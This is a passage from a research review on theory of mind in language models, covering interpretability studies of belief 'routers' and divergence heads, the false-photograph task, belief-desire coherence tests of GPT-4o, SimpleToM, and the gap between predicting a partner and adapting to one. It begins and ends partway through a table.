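| Question | Donor text | Usual answer | If the swap carries the colour | If it carries the choice of belief or reality |
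|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is | someone believes a bowl is green | red | green | blue |
| Anna thinks the cup is | in reality a bowl is green | blue | green | red |

Each of the three models gave the answer in the last column on all 90 of its test items, and never the donor's colour. As with the "beer" result in the lookback experiments, the copied vector could not have contained the first row's answer, because the donor text never mentions blue. Steele and colleagues call the copied directions a router because the directions select a colour without supplying one.

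The researchers found separate routers for belief and reality. When they swapped the two routers' sets of directions, the directions had at most 16% of their normal effect in the three main models and at most 20% in an instruction-trained Qwen model. The researchers had decided before running Mistral and OLMo-2 that anything under 30% would count as separate. If the models had used a single signal for "give the other colour" in both rows of the table, the two sets would have been largely interchangeable. Even the most similar directions in the two routers were 74 to 79 degrees apart, close to perpendicular.

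A swap could still work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To rule this out, Steele and colleagues removed the router from ordinary runs, with no donor text. If $W$ is the projection onto the router's directions, the vector $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = (I - W)\,\mathbf{h}.$$

In OLMo-2, removing the matching router cut accuracy from 0.956 to 0.000 on belief sentences and from 1.000 to 0.022 on reality sentences. The model tended to give the other colour instead. If it had only been confused, it would have got some answers right by chance. Removing a mismatched router or eight random directions made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 0.60 to 0.00 on belief and from 0.77 to 0.02 on reality. Both models evidently need the matching router to answer normally, which a successful swap alone would not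 have shown.

In one instruction-trained Qwen model, a router trained on sentences with "believes" also worked on sentences with "reckons" and "is convinced", so the router does not depend on one verb.

As a control, Steele and colleagues copied the belief router into questions that were already about a belief. This should have changed nothing, but in Qwen models it disrupted some of the answers. They attribute the disruption to donor activations that differ slightly from those in normal text. If so, the copied directions carry something besides the choice between belief and reality. In Mistral the control was uninformative, because copying the router left answers unchanged about as often (67%) as copying random directions did (63%).

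The evidence is also narrow, as it comes from models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and a few sentence templates with short lists of names, objects and colours. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models reached the required accuracy on only one of five samples of texts, though the 14-billion-parameter model reached it on all five.

### What a probe finds at the colour word

Steele and colleagues also trained a probe to tell whether a colour word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe was 100% accurate at every layer from 1 to 28. This seems to conflict with the finding that the value slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality.

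The two results are compatible because a probe can read information whether or not the model uses it. The word "blue" comes shortly after "believes", and starting in the first layer, attention can carry information about earlier words to later ones. The interventions tested which directions at the colour word determine the colour in the answer, and those directions worked almost equally well for belief and reality.

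But the model may still use the distinction at the colour word to guide attention. The router has to lead to "blue" and not "red", so attention heads need some way to tell the two words apart. In a lookback, they would use the address, which is at the same token as the payload but can occupy different directions. The search for the value slot rewarded only changes of colour, so it would have found the payload and missed the address.

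Researchers could test this by taking the directions that the probe reads and swapping them between "blue" and "red", while leaving the value slot unchanged. If the model then answered that Anna thinks the cup is red, those directions would be working as an address.

### Whether the router is a pointer

Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they have not tested this. They changed the residual stream at the question rather than the attention queries through which a pointer works. A more direct test would be to copy only the queries from the donor run and check whether attention moves from "red" to "blue".

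If the router is a pointer, it does not have to contain a code for "belief". In Prakash and colleagues' account of CausalToM, the pointer combines ordering IDs for a character and an object. Anna is the first character in her text. If the donor text also has one believer, that person is the first character there, so copying "first character" into "The cup is" would lead to Anna's colour. The sentences are in random order, which rules out a pointer to "the first colour" but not one to "the first character".

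A text with two believers would distinguish between these explanations. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue, Ben believes it is green, and it is really red. A code for "first character" would lead to the colour believed by whoever comes first in the text, while a general code for "belief" would favour neither blue nor green.

Results on nested beliefs hint that routers can specify whose view to use. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions learned from questions about what one person believes transferred at 90% to questions about what a second person thinks the first believes, and at 100% the other way, so both kinds of question used the same value slot. But in Qwen2.5-14B, nested questions had their own router, and exchanging it with the ordinary belief router had no effect, whereas a single code for "not reality" would have served both kinds of question. Each result comes from only one model,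 and Steele and colleagues treat them as preliminary.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a model's internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion is a matter of degree. Prakash and colleagues credit these criteria to Bortoletto's group, apparently because they swapped two citations.

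The criteria concern what the model itself treats as true, not what it takes a character to believe. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to models' own beliefs. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately well on coherence. Steering reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use, and probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether their router meets the criteria. But a model can also be right or wrong about a claim such as "Anna believes the cup is blue", so the criteria can be extended to claims about a character's beliefs.

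Accuracy requires the state to be right where we would expect the model to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why accuracy alone is not enough. They had earlier examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" to be true. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". The probes were detecting something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. The belief probes on BigToM could have the same problem, because the stories all follow one template.

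A coherent state must stay the same when a sentence is reworded and change appropriately when the meaning changes. The evidence for characters' beliefs is mixed. The router worked with three different verbs, but neutral changes disrupted Bortoletto's probes. A stricter test would include sentences such as "Anna does not believe the cup is blue." Coherence alone wouldn't show that a state tracks what the model represents as true, since a state that tracked what most people in the West believe could also be coherent.

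Uniformity means the same code works across subjects. The value slot worked for materials as well as colours, but Prakash and colleagues found that the answer pointer occupied different subspaces in CausalToM and BigToM. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion partly because a code that changes between subjects is of little help in reading beliefs about a new one.

The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the state as people rely on beliefs. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend something else. The router experiments meet part of this requirement, because removing the router changes the answer. But the answer was always a colour, so the experiments don't show whether the model also uses the state to draw conclusions and decide what to do, as people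 do with beliefs.

The companion paper by Steele and colleagues shows that one of these uses can be changed without changing the other. They gave Qwen2.5-3B the colour of an object and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Directions trained to change the colour the model reported did so every time, but never changed who it said should get the object. Directions trained to change the recipient also worked every time, and changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The two uses were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

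In that experiment the colour was a plain fact, not a character's belief. The equivalent test for Anna would change the model's answer about what colour she believes the cup is, then ask the model which cup she will pick up when asked for the blue one.

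## Whether the machinery is specific to minds

A photograph can go out of date just as a belief can, although it has no mind. If someone photographs Sally's marble in the basket and Anne then moves it to the box, the photograph still shows it in the basket. A language model could use the same method to find where the photograph shows the marble and where Sally thinks it is. Models already use ordering codes to find objects in boxes, a task that doesn't involve beliefs. It is less clear whether the step that selects an outdated fact over the current one is equally general.

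### The false-photograph task

Zaitchik-Samet (1989) devised the false-photograph task in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* and published it the following year under the name Zaitchik. She wanted to test the common explanation that three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because they misunderstand how minds form beliefs. If that were the whole problem, they should have no trouble with photographs. In one of her puppet shows, Bert puts Rubber Duckie on the bed and photographs her, and then Ernie puts her back in the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its front hidden and asks where Rubber Duckie is in the picture.

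Photographs were no easier for children than beliefs. Three- and four-year-olds did no better than chance, and only five-year-olds reliably succeeded. In a second experiment, four-year-olds were right 94% of the time about beliefs but only 72% of the time about photographs. Just before the photograph question, they had correctly said where the object was now and where it had been when the puppet took the picture. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that young children have trouble with representations in general, not only with beliefs.

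Other psychologists doubt that the two tasks measure the same ability. Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, found them equally hard on average, but a child's result on one only weakly predicted the same child's result on the other. Josef Perner had also objected that a "false" photograph is a true record of an earlier scene, so a child can answer by remembering that scene. Sally's belief, by contrast, is wrong about where the marble is now.

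Children with autism often pass photograph tasks but struggle with false beliefs, and *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports the same pattern in some deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign. This looks like a difficulty specific to minds, but *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which children with autism did no better on photographs than on beliefs. The photograph in that experiment showed an empty scene, which made its content less striking.

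Apperly and colleagues also built a nonverbal version for eleven people with brain injuries. Participants had to find an object in one of two boxes, using a clue that became misleading when a man swapped the boxes. The clue came either from a woman who had missed the swap or from a photograph taken before it. Patients who had trouble with the woman's belief also had trouble with the photograph, and the others managed both.

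### A disputed control in brain research

Neuroscientists use the photograph task as a control. They scan people reading stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs, then look for brain regions that respond more to the belief stories. *Taking common ground into account* found several such regions, including the temporo-parietal junctions, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on each side of the brain. Researchers still use this comparison, for example in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*. Many researchers consider the right temporo-parietal junction specialised for thinking about other people's thoughts.

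Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, questioned this interpretation. Their fifteen participants read the photograph stories more slowly and made the most mistakes when asked what the photograph showed. People with better working memory made fewer of these mistakes. Since activity in the right temporo-parietal junction falls as working memory load rises, the region might respond less to photograph stories simply because they are harder. Mitchell adds that a similar region responds when people redirect their attention in tasks that don't involve other people.

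Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, describes a dispute among psychologists about whether people need a mechanism specifically for reasoning about minds in addition to general abilities such as working memory.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues brought the comparison to language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is also one of the lookback models. They wrote matched prompts about beliefs, photographs and lists in the programming language Python. In shortened form, one set looks like this:

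| | Keeps the old value | Has the new value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice sees Bob move the truck, then drives away. | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue. Bob then moves it. | Bob moves the truck, and then the photographer takes the picture. | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
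| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1] = 'S'` | `b = a`, then `a[1] = 'S'` | What is `b[1]`? |

In the Python prompts, `a` is a list whose second item, `a[1]`, starts as "R" and later changes to "S". With `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate list, so `b[1]` is still "R" after the change. With `b = a`, `b` is a second name, or alias, for the same list, so `b[1]` becomes "S" too.

Sahin and colleagues call a belief, picture or copy diverged when it no longer matches the world. To find the attention heads that carry this information, they ran the model on a source prompt and a target prompt, then copied one head's output at the final token from the source run into the target run.

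Some pairs differed in divergence but had the same answer. For example, the truck in the source story might start on Elm Avenue and move to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing. In the target story, it might start on Juniper Lane and move to Elm Avenue while Alice watches. The answer to both is "Elm Avenue". If a head carries only the information that Alice's belief is outdated, copying its output should push the target answer towards "Juniper Lane", which is wrong for both stories. The lookback experiments relied on the same kind of evidence when a swap made a model answer "beer".

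Other pairs changed the answer but not the divergence, and a third kind changed both. For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

$$s^{(\ell,h)} = \big(f(p^*)[y_c] - f(p^*)[y_t]\big) - \big(f(p)[y_c] - f(p)[y_t]\big).$$

Here $p$ is the target prompt in a normal run, $p^*$ is the same prompt with the head's output replaced, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's logit, or raw score, for answer $y$. $y_t$ is the target's correct answer, and $y_c$ is the answer the swap should favour. If "Juniper Lane" is 6 logits behind "Elm Avenue" before the swap and 2 behind after it, the head's score is 4.

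### Divergence heads and answer heads

The heads that responded most to divergence in the belief stories were in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded most to a change of answer were in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were in both groups. When both changed at once, the sum of a head's two separate scores predicted its new score almost perfectly across all 1,920 heads (r = 0.98). The correlation was 0.81 with the divergence scores alone and 0.72 with the answer scores alone. Shuffling the heads within each layer removed most of the fit, so the fit doesn't merely reflect which layers matter.

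The researchers then compared the heads' scores between tasks:

| Tasks compared | Correlation when divergence changes | Correlation when the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

For divergence, beliefs resembled code even more than photographs. This counts against the idea that the model has merely memorised Sally-Anne stories, because a memorised story would not help with `a.copy()`. A more abstract template could still apply to all three tasks. The correlations also depend on relatively few heads, since most have little effect. Of the 1,920 heads, only 49 had a statistically significant effect for divergence in beliefs, and 19 for divergence in photographs.

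The answer heads are even less specific to minds. Their scores on the belief stories correlated closely (r = 0.91) with their scores on plain stories that had no belief or photograph, where the only question was where something was.

Sahin and colleagues repeated part of this work on Gemma-2-27B-it and again found divergence heads below answer heads, an overlap between beliefs and photographs, and an additive fit of 0.99. They did not repeat the steering experiments, so the evidence that one task's signal works in another comes only from Qwen.

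### Steering beliefs with photographs and code

The same head could carry a different signal for each task. To test whether the signals were interchangeable, Sahin and colleagues measured how the average output of each of 22 divergence heads differed between diverged and up-to-date prompts, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then added the difference from one task to the heads' outputs in another, scaled to the size that was normal for that task.

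On belief prompts, the belief direction moved the model towards the other answer by 20.9 logits more than a random direction did. The photograph direction moved it by 23.2 and the code direction by 15.6. Even a shift of 15.6 logits multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about six million. Reversing the directions reversed the effects, and giving each head a different head's direction had almost no effect.

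Transfer was weaker when the model was working on photographs or code. The table gives each effect as a share of what the task's own direction achieved:

| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

If all three tasks used exactly the same signal, every number would be close to 100%. More likely, they share part of a signal and each task adds something of its own. The shared part is enough to change the model's preference almost completely on the belief task, but a signal taken from the belief task has only about a third of the normal effect on the code task.

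### From divergence to a lookback

The answer heads still have to find "Elm Avenue" or "Juniper Lane" in the text. Sahin and colleagues suspected that the divergence signal helps direct the heads' attention, so they changed the residual stream just before the main answer heads, in layers 42 to 46. In false-belief stories, these heads normally gave the old location 11.5% of their attention and the current one 3.5%. Subtracting four times the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts made the heads attend more to the current location. Adding it to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect.

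The researchers also changed only the answer heads' queries, which tests for a pointer more directly than swapping whole vectors, as the lookback study did. Putting the queries from a steered run into a normal run reproduced about a third of the shift in the model's preference. Keeping the steering but restoring the normal queries undid 21% of the shift on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts. Restoring the queries of other heads undid 5% and 7%, respectively. The signal therefore works partly by changing where the answer heads attend, but it must also act in other ways.

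Steering often shifted the model's preference without changing its answer. It lowered accuracy from 93% to 64% on true-belief stories, but only from 97% to 94% on false-belief stories.

Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal and the lookback are parts of one process. The signal would select either the stored value or the current one, and a lookback would then fetch the word. This could fill a gap in the account of BigToM, which does not explain how the model chooses between two states of the same pitcher.

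The signal's meaning is harder to establish. In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is always the location that the text mentions first, so the signal might only mean "first". The researchers therefore wrote Python prompts that varied which item the question was about and how much other text surrounded the code. The divergence heads' outputs correlated strongly with the difference between copy and alias (0.85) and only weakly with the measures of position (0.21 at most). These results rule out a signal that encodes an exact position. However, the old value came before the new one in every program, so the signal could still encode which of the two values came earlier.

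In a further set of programs, the heads' outputs distinguished a copied list from an alias even after the researchers accounted for whether the item in question had changed. A code that only chose between an earlier and a later value would not explain this. This evidence is limited because the association was much weaker (0.28) and position had a larger influence.

When there are only two candidate locations, as with the two drinks in CausalToM, it is hard to tell a pointer to the old location from a bias against the current one. Suppose Bob drives the truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and then to Oak Street. Alice misses both moves, while Carol sees only the first. Both beliefs are outdated, but Alice would look on Elm Avenue and Carol on Juniper Lane. A signal that only marked beliefs as outdated could not produce both answers. Sahin and colleagues call for tests of this kind, with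 more than one believer.

### Social reasoning or retrieval of old facts

These results may mean that the model reasons about minds with general-purpose parts. It may first work out what Alice knows, then use a general step to select the old or new location. People also rely on memory and language when they think about one another, so using general-purpose parts does not rule out social reasoning.

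The experiments don't rule out a process specific to minds, because they change activations only at the final token, after the model has processed the whole story. By then the model may already have inferred that Alice missed the move. The corresponding evidence is quite different in each task. Alice drives out of sight in one, the photographer takes the picture too early in another, and the program contains `.copy()` in the third. Any process specific to minds would probably act on this evidence, so a test at the final token could miss it.

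A more sceptical interpretation is that the model doesn't reason about minds. It might have learned to retrieve an earlier fact in response to certain cues, such as a character having been away. Perner's objection to the photograph task applies here too. The model can answer the question about the photograph just by retrieving an old fact. If it treats Alice the same way, it doesn't have to represent her as being wrong about the present.

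Beliefs that were never true would be a good test of this interpretation. In the story about the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, but it never did, so the story has no earlier fact that matches the belief. If the divergence heads also controlled the answer to that story, they must do more than select an old fact. In all the belief stories that Sahin and colleagues used, the belief matches an earlier fact.

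For these simple stories, the sceptical interpretation needs fewer assumptions. It doesn't explain as easily Steele and colleagues' finding that models change their answers according to which painter a character saw, because the model can't get those answers by simply choosing the older colour. But the model could have learned to use seeing as a cue. Sahin and colleagues think their results favour general tracking of facts over memorised stories or a specialised mechanism. They add that failing to find a circuit specific to beliefs doesn't show that there is none, and they leave open whether the models reason about minds.

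### Heads and units that seem specific to beliefs

Other researchers do report parts of models linked to beliefs. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. The system tested small models on prompts in which a person's belief contradicts a fact the model has learned. For example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model must then identify where James thinks the final is, or where it really is.

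In Pythia-1B, disabling one attention head cut accuracy on what the person believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on reality stayed at 0.71. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on reality from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on beliefs to 1.00. Disabling random heads changed little. Wang and colleagues call these belief heads and found similar ones in OLMo models.

The effects are clear, but they do not justify the name "belief head". The prompt says that James believes the final is in Los Angeles, so a model can answer the question about him by repeating the city. A head that copies names from the text would therefore look like a belief head. If that head were removed, the model would answer with the fact it had learned. The supposed belief head's position in the two smallest Qwen models tested also fits copying better than reasoning about James, because it is in the first layer,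 where attention has access to little more than the separate words.

A photograph-style control would help to settle whether the head is specific to beliefs. The model would read that a misprinted ticket lists Los Angeles as the venue, then be asked which venue the ticket lists. If disabling the head impaired these answers as much as it impairs answers about beliefs, its role would not be limited to beliefs. Wang and colleagues report no such control.

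Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, did use controls of this kind. They looked for units, the individual numbers in a layer's output, that responded differently to stories about mental states than to matched stories that didn't require reasoning about them. One set of stories compared false beliefs and desires with things like outdated photographs and bus schedules. They then zeroed the selected units, at most 1% of the total, in 20 models.

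This reduced accuracy on tests of theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. It lowered accuracy slightly more than disabling the same number of the least responsive units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that models use shared machinery for both kinds of social understanding.

But disabling the same units reduced accuracy on an entity-tracking task, which involves no minds, about as much as on the social tasks. The researchers suggest that all three kinds of task may depend on entity tracking. The units may well respond more to stories about beliefs, but their contribution to the answer seems more general. This fits the results from Qwen, where heads that carry information about beliefs have a similar function for photographs and code.

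### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

Steele and colleagues tested whether models treat belief differently from other contexts, in a companion to their work on the router (the directions at the question that select a believed or a real colour). They drew on the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces, which holds that paintings, memories, beliefs and hypotheticals all work in the same basic way. Each, like an outdated photograph, is a context in which a thing can have properties that it lacks in reality. For example, a cup that is actually blue can be green in a painting.

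The researchers trained a small set of directions to make a model switch to the alternative colour in one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green." They applied the same directions to texts about beliefs, paintings and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect in the original context, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. They had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a shared mechanism, and Qwen and Falcon3 only just met that threshold.

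Belief did not stand out from other kinds of context in the models' activations. It was no further from hypotheticals than from the other kinds, although many philosophers and linguists regard beliefs and hypotheticals as logically very different. Directions learned from paintings transferred least well.

These experiments have much the same limit as the food truck experiments. Each text gave the cup one real colour and one alternative, so a signal that meant only "not the real one" could have worked in every context.

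Models need a more precise mechanism to tell apart several alternatives in the same text, and there is some evidence that they have one. Steele and colleagues tested larger models on what a character used to believe about a cup and what she believes now. The directions that selected the past belief did not affect answers about the present one, and vice versa. It remains open whether models also separate different kinds of alternatives this way, such as Alice's belief about a cup and a painting of the cup.

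## Whether models link beliefs, desires and actions in one causal theory

What Sally does depends on what she wants as well as where she thinks her marble is. If she thinks it is in the basket and wants it, she will go there, but if she is tired of it, she may go somewhere else. Some psychologists therefore hold that a theory of mind has to be an actual theory, a causal model of how beliefs and desires together produce actions. Someone with such a model can predict what a person will do from her beliefs and desires, and can infer what she believed or wanted from what she did.

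Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, turn this standard into three requirements. A theory of mind is coherent if it predicts actions by systematically combining a character's beliefs, her desires and the drawbacks of each action. It is abstract if the same principles apply when the subject changes, for example from fruit to films. It is consistent if its predictions and explanations come from one model, so that a belief inferred from an action would also predict that action.

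A theory can meet the requirements of abstractness and consistency without resembling a human one. For example, someone who thought that people walk towards food they hate would be consistent if she saw a man walk towards some apples and concluded that he hates apples.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built a system that, like AutoToM, applies Bayes' rule to a language model's estimates. This guarantees that the beliefs and desires it infers from actions are consistent with how it predicts actions from beliefs and desires. The system did better than language models alone, which have no such guarantee.

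### Fruit and films

Muchovej and colleagues tested coherence with a puzzle they call ContainerWorld. Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away in the opposite corner. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He likes at least one of the two fruits. The task is to predict which container he will open.

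Combining nine pairs of beliefs, three sets of desires and nine pairs of actual contents gives 243 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket" as its next word. They compared these with the predictions of six sets of rules. One set accounted for beliefs, desires and costs as a person would, and the others each left something out. GPT-4o's probabilities best matched the predictions of the human-like rules, which suggests that the model has a coherent theory.

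MovieWorld tests abstractness by moving the ContainerWorld puzzle to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the character has beliefs about the genres but can't ask anyone. Every ContainerWorld prompt has an exact counterpart in MovieWorld, with the early film in place of the box. GPT-4o's answers again matched the human-like rules best, but less closely than in ContainerWorld, and the second-best match was now a set of rules that left out beliefs.

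They also gave GPT-4o the action and asked for the missing belief, the missing desire or both. A model that applied one set of principles would answer almost identically in the two worlds, giving correlations close to 1:

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Correlation between the worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Belief | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desire | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
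| Belief and desire together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

### An inconsistent pair of answers

The third study asked whether GPT-4o's explanations fitted its own predictions within a single world. An example with invented numbers shows what a misfit looks like. Jason believes that the box beside him holds oranges and the distant basket holds apples. Asked what he will do, a model gives these probabilities:

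| Jason likes | Probability that he opens the basket |
|---|---|
| both fruits | 0.05 |
| only apples | 0.90 |
| only oranges | 0.02 |

Now Jason crosses the room and opens the basket. If the three sets of desires were equally likely beforehand, the model's own predictions imply that he likes only apples:

$$\Pr(\text{only apples} \mid \text{basket}) = \frac{0.90}{0.05 + 0.90 + 0.02} \approx 0.93.$$

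Suppose the model instead answers that he likes both fruits. This is compatible with his eating an apple, but it conflicts with the same model's prediction that a man who likes both has a 95% chance of taking an orange from the box at his side. By that prediction, liking both would make the walk unlikely.

Muchovej and colleagues used a strict measure and a lenient one. The strict measure compares the model's inferences with the probabilities that Bayes' rule derives from its predictions, like the 0.93 above. The lenient one checks only whether the inferred mental state, put back into the forward question, yields the action Jason took. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect scores they expected on both measures, in both worlds. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, though falling short of near-perfect scores doesn't by itself establish that.

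### How much the three studies show

The studies tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly, because language models struggle to recover causal models from statistical regularities. Nobody seems to have repeated the studies on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. A repeat would also have to fix weaknesses in the design.

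First, 85% of the right answers in ContainerWorld are "box". Jason crosses the room to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds one he likes. This happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, or 36 of the 243 prompts. The human-like rules fit GPT-4o's answers better than the rule "always say box" did, so the model must have got some of the 36 right, but the case for coherence rests on those few prompts.

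The imbalance also makes the correlation of 0.48 hard to interpret. If a model answered every ContainerWorld and MovieWorld prompt correctly except for 27 of the 36 MovieWorld prompts where the character should go to the later film, its answers would match on 89% of the prompts, but the correlation would be 0.47. A correlation of that size therefore doesn't mean that most of a model's answers changed, although this model would still fail on most of the prompts where beliefs and desires make a difference.

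The high correlation for beliefs may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts that asked for Jason's beliefs also gave the actual contents of the containers. A model that reported those contents as his beliefs would give the same answers in both worlds without any theory. GPT-4 made this kind of error on BigToM's backward questions.

Jason's desires often cannot be inferred from the prompt. Each prompt combines one of nine pairs of beliefs with one of two actions, giving eighteen combinations. Under the human-like rules, only four of these reveal what Jason likes, and four more rule out one possibility. In another five, he would open the box whatever he liked. In the last five, he opens the basket although no permitted desire would lead him to do so, for example when he thinks both containers hold only apples. A model that has to guess in ten of the eighteen cases could easily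 guess differently about fruit and films. Even a perfectly human-like reasoner would also fall short on the lenient test of consistency unless the researchers set aside the five cases that no permitted desire explains.

Muchovej and colleagues treat the probability of the word "box" as GPT-4o's confidence that Jason will open the box. The two differ because the word's probability also depends on wording and format. Ullman, for example, found that a stray double space changed a model's answer. A correlation also counts two replies that name the same container with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70 as a disagreement, even though a reader would see the same answer.

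GPT-4o's weaker agreement with the human-like rules in MovieWorld is harder to explain away, since the right answers are the same in both worlds. But waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking fifty steps, so a reader with a good theory of mind might still doubt that the character would wait that long.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what she does

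A simpler test of the link between belief and action asks about both in the same story. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators approved. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay or report it? If she paid, was that reasonable? Guessing would get half of each right:

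| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15% is far below chance, so GPT-4o's errors must have been systematic. It probably judged Mary by what the reader knows. It made the same mistake in a written answer about Emily, whose neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control because the toolbox contained a snake.

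The awareness scores probably overstate the models' ability. Mary and the characters in the other stories never know the crucial fact, so a model that always answered "not aware" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion parameters, scored 92%, while the three-billion-parameter version scored 62%. A bias towards "no" explains this more easily than a better understanding of minds in the smaller model. BigToM catches such biases with matching stories in which the character does know the fact, but SimpleToM has none. Some of the gap between the awareness and prediction scores may therefore arise because the bias helps models answer the awareness question but not the prediction question.

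That can't be the whole explanation, because reminding models of their own answer about awareness helped a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 97% on behaviour and 84% on judgement. It could evidently infer Mary's action from her ignorance once the prompt mentioned her ignorance, but it had failed to take that into account unprompted, a step that Wagner and colleagues say most tests skip. GPT-4o's judgement score improved less, to 42%, so the reminder was not enough for that model.

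Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked for ways to close the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind in three small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's awareness 99.4% of the time but her behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding brief training on an answered question from a related story raised it to 69.7%. The researchers take the improvement to mean that the original score understated what the model could do, but they caution that the help may have supplied something the model lacked.

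Putting a related question and its answer in the prompt, with no training, raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour questions to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgement questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. If both answers came from one representation of what Mary knows, an example that improved that representation should have raised both scores. More likely, the example taught the model how to answer one kind of question.

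Newer models still show this gap. *DialToM* (2026) compared how well 14 models inferred speakers' mental states in a dialogue with how well they forecast what would follow from those states. The two scores differed reliably for every model in all three domains tested. Gemini 3 Pro had the narrowest gap overall and DeepSeek V3 the widest.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they only test whether a model can answer questions about what others will do, which the paper calls literal theory of mind. They don't test functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. People who can predict a partner's behaviour usually act on the prediction, so psychologists can test prediction and assume that people will adapt. Van Duijn and colleagues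 call the failure of this assumption in models the knowing-doing gap.

Riemer and colleagues had models play a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. They measured adaptation by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the actual one:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the player's score in round $t$ (1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss) and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best reply would have scored. Against constant rock, the best reply earns 1 per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. The table compares each player's regret with the regret it would have had if it had made the best reply to its own predictions:

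| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
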